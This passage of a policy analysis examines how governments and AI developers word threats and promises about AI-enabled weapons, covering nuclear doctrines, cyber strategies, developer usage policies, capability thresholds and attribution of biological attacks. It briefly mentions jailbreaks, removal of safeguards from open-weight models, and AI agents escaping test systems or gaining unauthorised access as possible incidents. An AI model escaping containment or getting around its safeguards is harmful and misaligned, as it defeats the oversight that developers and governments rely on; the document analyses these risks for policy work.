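Britain comes closest to naming new technology in its nuclear policy. Its 2021 Integrated Review, a statement of foreign and defence policy, promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT unless they were in material breach of it. It reserved the right to review that promise if weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological capabilities, or emerging technologies with a comparable impact made this necessary. An AI-enabled weapon could fall into either category. As in the American case, the government would first have to change the promise, and the text does not commit it to a particular response.

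Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies. It also covers attacks on important state or military sites if they would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate, and conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. A biological attack would come under the first provision whether or not the weapon's makers used AI to design it, and an AI-run cyberattack on nuclear command systems could come under the second. Russia's rivals take its nuclear threats seriously. The US *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that Moscow threatens limited first use and also rehearses it.

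China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. It also promises never to use them against states without nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these promises rule out a nuclear response to any biological, cyber or conventional attack, whether or not it involves AI, but leave all non-nuclear responses open.

The United States doubts that China's no-first-use pledge will last. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review accepted that China's declaratory policy had not changed, but said that China's secrecy about its new nuclear forces raised questions about its future intentions. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that a larger arsenal could allow China to adopt limited first use. This fits Yoder's account of how a state's assurances become less believable as it grows stronger. China could point out that the United States has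 made no equivalent pledge.

### Statements about cyberattacks

NATO's members declared at their 2014 summit in Wales that cyber defence was part of collective defence. They would decide case by case whether a cyberattack should lead them to invoke Article 5, the clause of their treaty under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. In 2021 they added that the cumulative effect of several significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. This addition suits AI-enabled hacking well, since automation makes it easy to run many intrusions that are each too small to justify a response alone. But all the allies would have to be persuaded by the same evidence and agree to any decision.

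In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out the national position that a cyber operation causing death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack would give a state the right to defend itself. He also said that international law does not oblige a government to publish the evidence behind an attribution. Withholding the evidence protects intelligence sources, but outsiders must then judge the accusation by the government's reputation.

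The newest and broadest American text is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026. It explicitly addresses adversaries, along with the American public, Congress, industry and allies. The administration promises to dismantle networks, pursue hackers and spies, and sanction foreign hacking companies. It also says "we will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm", which leaves open responses ranging from tariffs to missile strikes.

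The Trump administration's cyber strategy criticises earlier administrations for ambiguity, but it does not specify a response to any kind of attack, leaving such matters to later policy documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors previous government policy, and carrying them out would involve many federal agencies and private firms.

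To show that it acts on its threats, the administration cites the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers, cyber support for the attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. These cases are good evidence that it is willing to act, but weaker evidence that it could respond to an anonymous attack, because Iran and Maduro were known targets.

The strategy treats AI mainly as a tool for defenders and an asset to protect. The administration wants AI systems that detect and deceive intruders, and it promises to secure data centres and models. Its only response directed at foreign AI is to "call out and frustrate" the spread of platforms that censor, surveil and mislead their users. AI-assisted hacking brings the same unspecified consequences as any other hacking.

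### Texts that deal with AI directly

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, with developers' voluntary cooperation, for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It directed the Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Officials can use the results to identify dangerous models. The memorandum contained no warning to foreign states or armed groups of any penalty for using them.

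The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes a similar approach and adds checks on materials. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the plan calls for enforcement in place of voluntary promises. It also assigns the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test frontier models for national security risks. These measures are deterrence by denial, but the purchasing requirement reaches only buyers who depend on federal money, and a hostile state can make its own DNA.

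In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump said that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention still has no verification body, and Trump did not say who would run the system, what data states would have to hand over, or what would happen to a state that failed the check. The third omission matters most for declaratory policy, because detection deters violations only if consequences follow.

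Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy organises the government's work under four headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond. "Respond" means limiting the harm from an outbreak and returning quickly to normal life, whatever caused it. That heading contains no threat against weapons-makers. The strategy does provide a basis for deterrence by resilience, and the same preparations also help against natural disease.

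### Promises about human control

Governments have been much more willing to make promises about their own use of AI, especially in nuclear command, than about how they would respond to its use by others. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* commits the United States "in all cases" to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

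TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reported that Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said in 2024 that Washington would "welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". China partly answered that November, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting.

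All five nuclear-armed members of the NPT have endorsed, in some form, the principle of keeping a human in the loop on nuclear weapons use, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The association calls this a "broad but loose consensus" because the wording differs between states.

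The differences affect what a state may do with AI. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, a state could let an AI system analyse radar data and report incoming missiles, as long as a person gave the launch order. The American formula is stricter because it also covers actions that inform the decision.

Congress used narrower language in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, the act states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's decisions on nuclear use, but it does not mention informing those decisions. The Trump administration returned to the wider formula in May 2026, in its national report for the NPT review conference. Two administrations that disagree about much else have thus made nearly the same promise.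 No outside inspector can check whether either kept it, but the continuity should ease the worry that an assurance will lapse when the government changes.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is meant to reassure other countries about a broad range of AI-enabled weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states commit to using military AI in keeping with international law, testing their systems and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, though these commitments are not legally binding. The first version also included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version omits it.

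None of these promises is directed at someone who uses AI to make a weapon. A government could keep every one of them while its scientists used AI to design a pathogen.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The dialogue was due to hold its next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

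According to the White House fact sheet, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xi had used the older term at the White House the day before, when he spoke of ensuring that AI development "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times. Neither term makes clear which systems the agreement covers, and the two governments would need to settle that before deciding which incidents to report.

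The American text does not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at a dinner in New York on 10 November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that the two governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as a plan at that point.

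Specialists have suggested what might trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said one likely case was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

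Triolo also said that before the channel can work, each government would need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that rule, an official could have a direct line to Beijing but not know of any incidents to report. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

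If the channel does work, it could help with attribution. A government could quickly tell the other side that an AI agent had escaped from a company's test system, giving it an innocent explanation to check before it retaliates. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message, so the warning would help only if it came with technical evidence.

### The gap around weapons development

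None of the statements described here commits a government to a specific response to AI-enabled weapons development. The warning to North Korea about passing on nuclear expertise comes close, but it names no penalty and concerns only one country. Britain's nuclear policy mentions emerging technologies but does not specify a response to them. The AI Action Plan includes measures to make weapons harder to develop but does not threaten those who try. These are prominent texts, most of them American, and a government might have made such a threat in a more recent or less prominent document.

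The table puts the main statements side by side. "AI named?" refers to the policy passage concerned and not to the whole document.

| Statement | Act covered | Response named | Main audience | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the current US wording | Significant non-nuclear strategic attack | Possible nuclear use | Adversaries, allies | No |
| *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* | Narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effect | Possible nuclear use | Adversaries, allies | No |
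| The same review, on North Korea | Transfer of nuclear technology, material or expertise | "Hold the regime responsible" | North Korea | No |
| UK Integrated Review, 2021 | Growing threat from weapons of mass destruction or comparable technologies | Review of a nuclear assurance | States without nuclear weapons | No |
| Russian nuclear doctrine, 2024 | Attack with weapons of mass destruction; disruption of nuclear forces; critical conventional threat | Possible nuclear use | Adversaries | No |
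| Chinese no-first-use pledge, since 1964 | Any non-nuclear attack | No nuclear use | All states | No |
| NATO summit statements, 2014 and 2021 | Serious or cumulative cyberattacks | Possible collective defence, case by case | Adversaries, members | No |
| White House cyber strategy, 2026 | Hostile cyber activity | Disruption, pursuit, sanctions; non-cyber means left open | Adversaries, public, industry | As a defensive tool |
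| US national security memorandum, 2024 | Dangerous abilities in AI models | Testing | US agencies, developers | Yes |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Misuse of AI and of synthetic DNA | Testing, screening of orders | Agencies, researchers, suppliers | Yes |
| Trump's UN speech, 2025 | Breach of the biological weapons ban | None beyond verification | All states | As a means of verification |
| US, UK and French pledge, 2022 | Their own nuclear decisions | Human control and involvement | Other states | No |
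| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Each other, other states | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | The signatories' own military AI | Lawful use, testing, ability to switch off | Other states | Yes |
| US–China channel, 2026 | AI incidents, undefined | Warning the other side | Each other | Yes |

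## What AI developers have already said

Governments have said little about the weapons development that comes before an attack, but AI developers address it directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed and forbids customers to write targeting software, mount weapons on drones, or alter a biological agent so that it becomes deadlier, spreads more easily or evades detection. The rule on biological agents doesn't mention weapons, so it could also apply to a scientist studying how a virus might evolve.

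Developers back these bans with promises about what they will do to users, to their own models and for governments. The promises about users are the least specific, although users are where a company can act most easily.

Google, Meta and xAI have their own terms, as do open-weight developers such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises do not bind these companies, so a drafter should check each one's current terms.

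### What happens to a user

The usual first response to a dangerous request is a refusal. The company may have trained the model to decline, or a separate filter may block the answer. Anthropic tells customers that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which is sensible because honest biologists will sometimes trigger the filters.

Anthropic's log of changes to its safety framework still includes the plan for such safeguards that it published in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The plan, which Anthropic described as non-binding, has four layers. Anthropic would vet users who need looser limits and run classifiers (models that score prompts and answers as they appear). It would also review conversations more thoroughly afterwards and respond quickly when someone found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards).

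Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to a particular penalty. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. This lets the company act on suspicion alone but doesn't commit it to act. The policy doesn't link the penalty to the seriousness of the request, so someone who asks for help with a nerve agent could receive a warning or lose the account. OpenAI's users "may" lose access or face other, unnamed penalties, and they can appeal.

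OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April statement about shootings, bombings and other attacks, explains more of the procedure. Automated systems flag an account and trained staff read the conversation in context. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI will "aim to immediately revoke access". It also looks for the user's other accounts and tries to prevent new ones, and most cases go no further than this.

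OpenAI states firmly that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This test suits someone about to attack a school better than someone who will spend a year learning to grow a pathogen. By the time the danger is imminent, that person may no longer need the chatbot. However, OpenAI's criteria are flexible, and a user can meet them without mentioning a target, a method or a date.

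The only misuse that Anthropic's usage policy commits the company to report to the authorities is child sexual abuse and exploitation. The company remains free to report a weapons case, but the policy contains no warning to would-be weapon-makers that it would.

Neither usage policy promises to warn other AI companies about a banned user. Anthropic's 2024 plan mentions a process for sharing threat intelligence with "relevant partners", but does not specify who they are or whether the intelligence would identify anyone. If companies do not share names, a person banned by one provider can open an account with another.

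### How a capability threshold works

Developers' promises about their models depend on capability thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic training, and the upper concerns new and more dangerous weapons.

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's lower threshold, called High, and the safeguards that go with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the testing and uses the same definition, but calls the level Tier 2. OpenAI published this second document in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

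A model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, every improvement could look small and no model would ever reach High.

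The definition does not quantify "meaningful". Suppose 2 novices in 100 would succeed with the tools of 2021 and 6 in 100 with the model. The success rate would triple, but 94 novices would still fail, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the model has reached High.

**Evaluation.** Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on tasks that stand in for weapons work. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later get more out of it with better prompts or tools.

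**Judgement.** OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations, and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In some past cases it treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but it means outsiders cannot predict from the threshold exactly when the company will act.

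Anthropic has had similar trouble with a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

**Required safeguards.** Once a model reaches High capability, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. These measures must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The definition of severe harm depends on which OpenAI document applies. In the Preparedness Framework, it means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

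When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If OpenAI considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not release the model without further measures. If it considers the risk acceptable, it may release the model but must record its reasoning, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Outside experts may advise, but the procedure gives them no veto.

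The procedure also needs people to carry it out. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### When a model reaches the upper threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more at the upper threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst known biological agents. It also does so if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

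This is the strictest promise in either company's framework, but it does not specify what would end the halt. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI could in principle set a modest standard, meet it and resume work.

The framework is also changing while it is in use. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The changes OpenAI described in August add monitoring and security, so they do not look like an attempt to escape the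 old rules, but a commitment is less reassuring if the company can revise it just as it begins to apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its frontier safety framework, sets the upper threshold at a model that lets a team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The test applies to a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The resulting weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

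At this point, Anthropic promises to apply protections "at least as strong" as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, but it does not promise to stop development. Governments can therefore expect the two companies to react differently to a very dangerous biological model.

The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models above the upper threshold, it recommends safeguards good enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some merit, but a promise that depends partly on the company's view of its competitors is harder to rely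 on.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has adequately addressed the risks. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement is a useful check on the excuse that someone else would have released the model anyway.

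Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The first version of 2026 replaced a framework under which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Someone judging a company's statement should therefore check whether the company can revise it, as well as what it promises.

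### What developers promise governments

Most of the promises to governments are about general information. If a model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold, the company will identify the most worrying ways someone could use it to make a weapon, recommend how to detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers. That could help a health ministry or customs service prepare, but it would not tell them about a particular user. The policy sets no deadline and does not specify which governments would receive the information.

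OpenAI promises little on incident reporting beyond what the law requires. After an incident, the company considers whether it has a legal duty to report it and whether any other outreach is "advisable". If it must report, it collects the relevant information and informs the authorities by the required deadline. The promise therefore offers little to countries that don't legally require companies to report incidents.

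Nuclear weapons receive separate treatment because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or greatly speed up work on a nuclear one without detection, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. It makes no similar promise to consult other governments.

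The table compares only OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column shows how much freedom the wording leaves.

| Developer and text | Trigger | Promised act | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | | | |
| Anthropic, usage policy | "If we suspect that you may have violated" the policy | Warn, limit, suspend or terminate access | "May" |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Breaking or getting round the rules | Loss of access or "other penalties" | "May" |
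| OpenAI, community safety statement | A "bannable offense" | Revoke access immediately | "Aim to" |
| OpenAI, community safety statement | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Notify the police | Firm verb; OpenAI judges the risk |
| **Models** | | | |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | "Maintain or improve on" current protections | "Will", but no guarantee against adaptive attackers |
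| Anthropic, upper threshold | Model replaces scarce specialists | Extend protections to more uses | "Will" |
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful" help to novices | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release | "Require"; leadership decides |
| OpenAI, Critical | New threat, or full automation of the work | "Halt further development" | Firm verb; no standard yet for ending the halt |
| **Governments** | | | |
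| Anthropic, upper threshold | Model replaces scarce specialists | Share threat pathways and policy advice | "Will"; no deadline |
| OpenAI, incident response | Incident "determined to be reportable" | Report to the authorities | "Will"; duty depends on the law |
| OpenAI, Critical | New threat, or full automation of the work | "Contribute towards" better policy and pandemic preparedness | No recipient or amount named |

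### How a company differs from a state

A company's own penalties are small. It can close an account, sue or pass evidence to prosecutors, but only a court can impose anything heavier. A provider may have a good chance of catching violations on its own service and may penalize every violation it catches. But if the only penalty is a ban, C in the deterrence condition is no greater than the account's value to the user, and it is smaller still if the user can switch to a rival or an open-weight model. Bans therefore deter mainly by denial, because they interrupt the project, and they work only to the extent that the user cannot find equivalent help elsewhere.

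Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report, which disclosed its five pathogen and toxin cases, that AI providers will keep gaining "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", according to Scripps News. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

The same report shows the limits of that advantage. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists in its case studies intended harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also reports. A company can read the questions but cannot inspect the laboratory or interview the researcher's colleagues. A government may be able to do both but may not know where to look. Vague promises to share information are a problem because companies and governments each hold evidence the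 other needs.

Developers are also policing their own customers. A company that blocks too many requests may lose legitimate biologists to a competitor, and one that blocks too few may help someone commit an atrocity. Both concerns influence how developers word their policies. OpenAI, for example, tells users that it assumes "the very best" of them and that it will hold them accountable for misuse.

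Some of those customers are governments. OpenAI may grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", and it supports national security work that meets its conditions, including that customers preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions such as the use of force. The policy doesn't specify whether an exception could cover weapons development. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) is clearer. In its example, Anthropic may let selected government bodies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but the ban on designing or using weapons remains. Anthropic's main usage policy allows contracts to tailor restrictions more generally. Foreign rivals may doubt a company's claim that it keeps AI out of weapons work if its own government can negotiate different terms.

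### Reassurance and the charge of marketing

Much of this text is meant to reassure people who do not intend to make a weapon. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets qualifying researchers apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for regulators. Such text can also reassure investors and business customers that the company has thought about the event most likely to ruin it.

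Critics often say that such documents are marketing. A developer that warns its new model may be dangerous also advertises how powerful the model is. A long framework can make a company look responsible while words such as "may", "aim" and "sufficiently" leave it free to do what it would have done anyway. The framework may also persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary. A company cannot refute this criticism with the text alone, because an insincere company could publish the same words.

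The companies reply that publication makes them more open and changes how they behave. When OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it said it was important to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists. Anthropic (2026) gave greater transparency and accountability as reasons for rewriting its policy, which it calls voluntary, this year. It also argues that public goals push its staff to do work they might otherwise put off in favour of commercial priorities.

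Anthropic has also published some of its own failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were easy to admit because Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, but a company interested only in publicity could have kept quiet about them.

Spending and research delays are better evidence. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and says that tighter security has delayed its research. In CSET's terms, the monitoring is an instalment cost because OpenAI has to keep paying it. Both claims come from OpenAI itself, and the measures address cyberattacks and models that escape control more than people seeking biological weapons. They make it more believable that OpenAI will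 pay for safeguards on its models, but they are little evidence of whether it would report a paying customer.

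## Checking which responses can be carried out

Before a government can punish an attacker, it has to detect the event, establish who was responsible, decide what to do and then do it. A weakness at any stage weakens the whole threat. If a government has an 80 percent chance of completing each stage, and the chances are independent, it will punish the right attacker only about 41 percent of the time. Recovery does not depend on establishing who was responsible, because doctors can treat patients without knowing who made them ill.

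The drafter should check which capabilities exist at each stage of a response, who owns them, how fast they work and how much of them the speaker can show in public. The ministry that writes the statement may own very few of them.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In the United States, state and local health departments do much of the outbreak detection, using federal money. In an August 2026 report for Harvard's Belfer Center that includes an inventory of American capabilities, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find this system fragmented and poorly funded. BioWatch, the federal system meant to give early warning of a deliberate release, has not kept up with the range of pathogens and delivery methods an attacker might use.

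Most tests find only the pathogen they are designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. The non-profit SecureBio is expanding metagenomic monitoring of wastewater, but the United States has not adopted it nationally.

Funding has also fallen. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants for disease monitoring and laboratories. A federal court ordered the department to restore the money to 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues, but the order does not cover the other states. The lost funding matters for attribution as well as public health, because when an engineered pathogen first appears in a poorly monitored area, it is hard to tell whether it is new or earlier cases were missed.

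The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy set the government a target of being able to characterise a biological threat within a week of getting a suitable sample. That week doesn't include the time before a doctor thinks to send one. A government can safely publish how many places it monitors and how quickly its laboratories return results, but it may want to withhold what its tests would miss.

Evidence of a weapon still in development is more likely to be held by private companies. Someone might question several AI models, order DNA from several suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Each step can look harmless, and no single company sees them all, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose tamper-evident records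 that would show a DNA supplier how a customer had designed a sequence. The technology is mature, but they warn that institutions have limited capacity to review such records and act on them.

### What a developer can find on its own service

After a classifier flags a conversation, a provider can look for the user's other accounts by comparing payment details, phone numbers, devices, network addresses and the questions asked. Linking accounts helps when someone splits a project into innocent-looking pieces, but it can connect unrelated people, since everyone in a university department may share a network. The provider sees less when customers reach its model through another company's product, and it may see nothing if it has agreed not to store their conversations.

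If malicious users are rare, as they probably are, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate classifier will be innocent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people seeking help with a weapon. Its classifier catches 90 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. These numbers and the ones for human review in the last row of the table are illustrative.

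| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after human review, if reviewers keep 80% of true flags and dismiss 99% of false ones | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

Catching every malicious user would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.9 to 1 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level would raise the share to about 8 percent. Human review helps much more in this example, but it also lets 18 of the 90 malicious users go.

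A company should therefore not promise to report every flag to the police. If an officer spent one working day on each of the roughly 10,090 flags, checking them all would occupy about 46 officers for a year. More than 99 percent of the people investigated would be innocent, and many would probably be biologists. The police might soon stop reading the reports, including the 90 correct ones.

The company could more sensibly promise that a trained person will review every flag within a stated time and report any case that meets a published test. At half an hour per flag, the review would take about three full-time staff a year. Before making the promise, the company should measure its own classifier's error rates, because it could do much better or worse than the one in this example. The example also counts each account only once, and a classifier that checks every conversation has many more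 chances to raise a false alarm.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Users of an open-weight model have their own copies of its files, so the developer cannot close their accounts or read their conversations. Taking the files off a website stops new downloads from that site but leaves existing copies working. A licence that forbids weapons work gives the developer grounds to sue, but only if it learns who broke the licence.

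Guerra's team found that safeguards on open-weight models are cheap to remove. She told RAND that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but that it is unclear whether anyone will manage to build them. She added that people can get around safeguards on closed models too. If someone steals a closed model's weights, its developer is in the same position as one that released them.

A developer of open-weight models can make believable promises only about what it does before release. It can promise to test a version with the safeguards removed, to leave dangerous biological data out of the training set, or to keep the weights private if the tests go badly. After release, it can warn the authorities about what the model can do so that they can tighten checks on DNA and equipment.

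### Natural, accidental or deliberate

Once people are ill, investigators need early samples, a record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list several signs of a deliberate attack: a novel or engineered agent, unusual patterns of illness in people, animals and plants, unusual symptoms, and a credible threat. Any of these signs can be misleading on its own.

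The locations of victims can help investigators identify the source of an outbreak. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In the 1990s the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory at the time, which pointed to an accidental release into the air.

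An attack with ordinary bacteria can look like a natural outbreak. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and more than 700 people fell ill. Health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned of the attack about a year later, when the cult's leader accused some of his followers. Nobody had engineered the bacteria, so no genetic test could have revealed the plot.

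Evidence that a microbe was engineered does not prove an attack, because researchers modify microbes for good reasons and laboratories have accidents. To tell an accident from an attack, investigators usually need staff and purchase records, messages or a witness. Police and intelligence agencies collect this evidence and are often reluctant to publish it.

Even a strong scientific lead can leave doubt about who carried out an attack. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, investigators collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain and searched them for rare mutations found in the letters. The results pointed to a flask at a US Army laboratory, in the care of a scientist named Bruce Ivins. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI then named him as the sole culprit. In 2011 a National Academies panel concluded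 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had been investigating laboratories in its own country, and a hostile government would be much less likely to hand over samples.

### Tracing an engineered pathogen to a laboratory

Laboratories leave traces in the DNA they modify. Researchers tend to favour certain building blocks and ways of joining fragments, and some add a watermark to recognise their own material. A machine-learning system can learn these patterns from sequences of known origin and then estimate which laboratory made a new one. In a 2020 competition, one system identified the right laboratory for 81.9 percent of engineered plasmids, the small loops of DNA that scientists use to carry genes.

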